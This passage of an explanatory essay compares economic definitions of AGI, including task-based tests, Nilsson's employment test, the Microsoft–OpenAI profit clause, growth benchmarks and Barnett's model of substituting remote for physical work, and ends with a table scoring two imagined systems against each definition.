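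The sample size also limits what the test can show. Even if the 240 freelance projects were a random sample and an AI passed every one, it could still fail about 1 per cent of all such projects, and that 1 per cent might be an entire trade. So although a test can show that a system doesn't meet a definition with "any" in it, passing the test doesn't prove that the system meets it.

The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to employment by giving AI models its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a trial of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, in which the models had to gather context and use tools as employees do. In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch later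 repeated the exercise with newer models, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, but the comparison is almost exactly the one Karpathy proposed when he asked whether an employer would give the work to an agent or an intern.

### The announcement of September 2026

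When Brockman announced "the AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra, he did not name a threshold that the model had passed. It had not reached AGI by the digital definition, which requires a model to match people on all the work they do well at a computer. GPT-6 Astra matched the professional on about 50 of the 240 freelance projects.

A definition based on paid work calls for comparing AI with people who do that work for a living, as those freelancers do, though Brockman could fairly object that they were specialists and that an ordinary office worker couldn't design an engagement ring either.

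Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, applied a more lenient definition to the stronger Claude Fable 5.2. That definition requires an AI to match most human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers, so it allows failures that Karpathy's "any" does not. Mollick concluded that the model "almost" met it. Simple errors and hallucinations were no longer the main problem, but the model still fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks. Mollick also noted that the definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

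## Definitions based on jobs, profits and growth

Karpathy's definition is based on tasks, while other economic definitions of AGI use broader measures, such as whole jobs, a company's profits or economic growth. These measures are closer to what people hope or fear from AI, but using them often changes which systems qualify as AGI.

### Whole jobs

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. An AI program passes Nilsson's test if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample of job titles, which includes computer programmers, paralegals and proofreaders, but also dishwashers, roofers' helpers and home health aides. Nilsson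 expected colleagues to complain that AI would never automate all of these jobs. He answered that humans do all of them, so "human-level" AI should be able to as well. Software that could do every digital task but no physical work would meet Karpathy's definition but be far from passing Nilsson's test.

*What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggests using vocational exams for the test. Assessors would list the economically important jobs and set an exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. Probably no person could pass them all, but MIRI expected an AGI to train itself for each job much faster than a person could. This version rewards the ability to learn an occupation, which Chollet considers the core of intelligence and Karpathy's definition does not mention.

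Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used a weaker standard. In 2012 and 2013 they asked about 550 people, mostly AI researchers, when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Among the 170 who replied, the median estimate was a 50% chance by 2040. A system that failed at bookkeeping could still meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, but it wouldn't meet Karpathy's.

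They later regretted not saying whether "most professions" meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. Suppose an economy has ten professions and 60 of every 100 workers are drivers. A machine that can only drive would qualify under the second meaning but not the first, and a machine that can do everything except drive would qualify only under the first.

CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition* quotes two of Patel's own definitions. His "ultimate" one is a system that can do about 98 per cent of jobs at least as well, as fast and as cheaply as a person. For near-term debates he prefers a system that can automate 95 per cent of white-collar work, because he expects robotics to take longer. Karpathy also accepted leaving out physical work, but Patel's near-term definition allows for some failure within white-collar work. If tax law is less than 5 per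 cent of that work, an AI that is very bad at tax law could meet Patel's near-term definition but not Karpathy's.

### Why a job is more than its tasks

An AI might reconcile a client's accounts, complete the tax return and write to the client as well as an accountant does, if someone hands it each task. Holding the accountant's job also requires remembering in March that the client never sent an invoice promised in November, deciding whether to chase it before filing the return, and taking responsibility if that decision was wrong.

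Some of this is more tasks, which a careful list would include, but responsibility is not a task. If the law requires a licensed person to sign the accounts, no AI can hold the whole job, however good it is at accounting.

Most jobs also mix digital and physical work. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, used the language model GPT-4o to label every job task in the O*NET database, and found that people could do 34 per cent of them remotely. But only about 13 per cent of occupations were ones where all five of the most important tasks could be done remotely. An AI that did every digital task could therefore change nearly every occupation but take over few completely.

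AI researchers seem to expect a very long gap between machines outperforming humans at every task and machines doing all jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation requires firms to deploy the machines as well as researchers to build them. Changes of wording alone can move such forecasts by 10 to 15 years, so neither date deserves much trust, but wording effects of that size can't explain the whole gap.

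A technology can also end a job without being able to do it. Online booking put many travel agents out of work, although a booking site can't do everything a good travel agent did.

### Replacement as the standard

In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, Miessler (2025) accepts Karpathy's definition as a good one for computer scientists, but thinks most people care about whether companies are actually replacing knowledge workers with AI. On this view the standard is low, because AI is competing with the mediocre half of the workforce rather than the best accountant in the firm. That half did not improve between the release of ChatGPT and October 2025, while AI products improved quickly. Developers can also work around a model's weaknesses by building software that finds the right documents, coordinates several models and supplies instructions for particular jobs. The result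 needs to be "just general enough" to replace the worker. Miessler therefore expected AGI before 2028, even if nobody had solved the problems Karpathy described.

The point about software around the model doesn't conflict with Karpathy's definition, which covers what a "system" can do, however many parts it has. Miessler's low standard is a real difference between the two definitions. He estimates that hundreds of millions of people would lose their jobs if AI replaced the weaker half of knowledge workers, and this could happen even if the AI still failed at difficult work.

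However, the number of workers replaced is a poor guide to how general a system is, since a company could dismiss a thousand customer-service staff because of a chatbot that can't do anything else. Nilsson saw this problem in 2005. He first required programs to perform people's jobs but then decided, as MIRI records, that it was enough to test whether we could automate them, partly because many existing jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips had. Miessler's question is useful to a government planning unemployment benefits, but the answer could become yes long before AGI exists or remain no for years afterwards.

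### A profit threshold in a contract

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for commercial rights to its technology. Under their agreement, those rights would end when OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a legal definition of the term. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The OpenAI Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" would have been very hard to apply in a dispute over Microsoft's rights.

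In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The figure came from a limit on investors' returns, not from a theory of intelligence. The test made commercial sense because Microsoft would not lose its rights before OpenAI could pay what it owed.

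A narrow product could pass this test. An AI system that only chose which advertisements to show people, and made $10 billion a year in profit, would reach $100 billion in ten years without being able to write a letter. But a system that could do every digital task as well as people might never make a profit. It might cost $80 an hour to run when the people it would replace cost $50. Or it might be cheap to run but have equally good rivals, so that competition pushed its price down towards its running cost and customers got nearly all the benefit. A system could lose its "ability" to generate $100 billion because a rival cut prices, even though the system had not changed.

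In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, the companies said the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged but did not state it, so it is unclear whether the profit figure still applied after the panel was introduced.

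Two months later the companies dropped the clause, replacing an event they had struggled to define with fixed dates. Under the April 2026 agreement, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service prompted the renegotiation.

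### AI that changes the growth of the economy

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already dismissed companies' own claims to have reached an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In Patel's 2025 interview with him, *Satya Nadella*, he said to look for economic growth instead. His benchmark was a world economy growing at 10 per cent a year, which would double output in about seven years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent. He expected the main winners to be the industries that use AI rather than technology companies, so AI could meet his benchmark without producing enormous profits for its makers.

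The growth test resembles an older definition, that of "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky defined the term in 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that causes such a transition. It could do tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Or it could itself be the technology that causes the transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

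Karnofsky wanted the term to include AI that lacks many human abilities. A system that only read scientific papers and designed experiments could be transformative if it sped up science enough, but it would not meet Karpathy's definition because it could not do other digital work, such as payroll. A system that did all digital work, however, might not meet Karnofsky's wage condition. Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs Americans can do from home pay about 46 per cent of US wages, and the share is probably lower in countries where more people farm.

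*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that nobody has made clear what would count as "comparable to the industrial revolution". Open Philanthropy later reported that most people misunderstood the definition based on this phrase, perhaps because they had so often heard "4th industrial revolution" used to mean something milder.

### Would AGI raise growth at all?

Karpathy expects no such jump. He told Patel that he had looked for a while for AI's effect in gross domestic product (GDP) figures, then noticed that computers and mobile phones were not visible there either. The first iPhone had no App Store, and its effects arrived over many years as people found uses for it. He thinks every important technology spreads this slowly, so the effects average out into the same steady growth of about 2 per cent, and that AI will follow the same pattern.

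Patel replied that AGI differs from earlier technologies because "it's labor itself". People have to find uses for a new tool, whereas a capable immigrant finds a job or starts a company without anyone planning it, and AGI could be like billions of such immigrants. He argued that population growth had driven much of past economic growth by supplying people to have ideas and carry them out, and that this source of growth had stalled in the richest countries. Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown at 10 per cent or more for decades when they had many able people and room to catch up. They did so without AGI, so fast growth alone can't prove that AGI exists.

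Karpathy answered that computers had been labour too, since they took over calculation and record-keeping that people used to do, yet growth had not changed. He accused Patel of assuming a sudden jump with no precedent. Patel cited the industrial revolution as a precedent, because growth rose from about 0.2 to 2 per cent a year without any single decisive invention. Karpathy doubted the records from before that time, but said he was willing to be convinced.

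Patel and Karpathy disagree largely because they had different systems in mind. Patel was asking what happens once AI can fully replace a person at a computer. Karpathy was describing the period before a system meets his own definition, when AI does some things, fails at others and gradually improves. His observation about computers is also weaker than it sounds, because growth might have fallen below 2 per cent without them. In that case, computers had a large effect that would not show up in a steady growth rate.

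Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks Karpathy contradicts himself by expecting an intelligence explosion and an "extremely vertical" curve while growth stays at 2 per cent. The vertical curve is consistent with steady 2 per cent growth, which multiplies output about 380 times in three centuries. But Karpathy did contradict himself when Patel asked whether AI would continue a "hyper-exponential" trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. He agreed, then said a few minutes later that the rate would stay the same. Mowshowitz adds that gradual progress can still end in a drastic change, and that a single invention such as cheap fusion power would disturb the trend.

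### Can digital work replace physical work?

In an article for Epoch AI, Barnett tries to calculate what would happen if AI automated all remote work, which is almost the situation the digital definition describes. The answer depends mainly on how easily digital work can replace physical work. If this is difficult, office work could follow US farming, which shrank to 1 or 2 per cent of the economy as it became more productive. If it is easy, office work could grow as it becomes more productive and drive wider economic growth, as the British textile industry did.

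Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is below 1, the two kinds of work mostly need each other, as in the case of food and other goods. If it is well above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Barnett's model is

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Y is output, R and N are the amounts of remote and non-remote work, A is the level of technology, and α is the weight of remote work, which Barnett set at 0.34. In an example that shows the effect of σ, Y, R, N and A all start at 1, and AI then multiplies remote work by 100.

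With σ at 0.5, output rises only to about 1.5. Even unlimited digital work would hardly increase it further, because the supply of builders, nurses and drivers would still be limited. If half of the displaced office workers move into physical jobs, N rises by about a quarter and output reaches 1.9. This is Barnett's pessimistic case, in which GDP roughly doubles. Over ten years, that would mean growth of about 7 per cent a year, which is extraordinary but still below Nadella's benchmark. With σ at 10, the same hundredfold increase in remote work multiplies output by about 31, even if nobody changes jobs.

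Barnett thinks the high figure is more realistic, mainly because of what happened during the Covid-19 pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers moved to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9 per cent, and much of that fall could have come from people leaving work altogether. This is weak evidence, because the tasks that moved home were the ones easiest to do there, and government spending supported the economy in the meantime. People who moved home also kept doing the same work, so the shift tells us little about whether more remote work, such as accounting, could replace in-person work, such as nursing.

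The main published criticism is that a single σ can't describe such a large change. Companies can replace business trips with video calls quite easily, but once they have replaced them all, more video calls don't help. One model has two industries, one mostly digital and one mostly physical, each needing both kinds of work in nearly fixed proportions. At first, customers readily switch to the digital industry's products, so σ for the whole economy starts at about 10. Then that industry runs short of the physical work it needs, σ falls sharply, and in one version of the model output stalls at about 2.3 times its old level. Some estimates of how easily US industries can swap one input for another are close to zero, so even Barnett's pessimistic value of 0.5 could be too high.

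The weight of 0.34 may be too low, because it treats all tasks as equally valuable and people who can work from home earn more than average. With a weight of 0.46, the limit in the pessimistic case before anyone changes jobs rises from about 1.5 to 1.85. The same AI could therefore pass or fail a growth test because of facts about nursing and construction that are unrelated to its abilities.

### Two imagined systems

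Suppose one system can do all digital work, including whole jobs, as well as the people who do it now, but costs more than they do. Suppose also that a second system only chooses advertisements but can earn its owner more than $100 billion in profit. The table is based on the assumptions that the first system's cost keeps companies from using it widely and that the second system replaces hardly any workers.

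| Definition | Does all digital work, costs more than people | Only chooses advertisements, very profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Digital definition | Meets | Fails |
| Employment test | Fails: no physical jobs | Fails |
| High-level machine intelligence | Fails: most professions include physical work | Fails |
| Able to automate 95 per cent of white-collar work | Meets, if cost doesn't count | Fails |
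| Companies are replacing knowledge workers | Fails | Fails |
| Able to generate $100 billion in profit | Fails | Meets |
| Transformative AI | Fails on wages because of its cost, but could qualify through science | Fails |
| World growth of 10 per cent | Fails | Fails |
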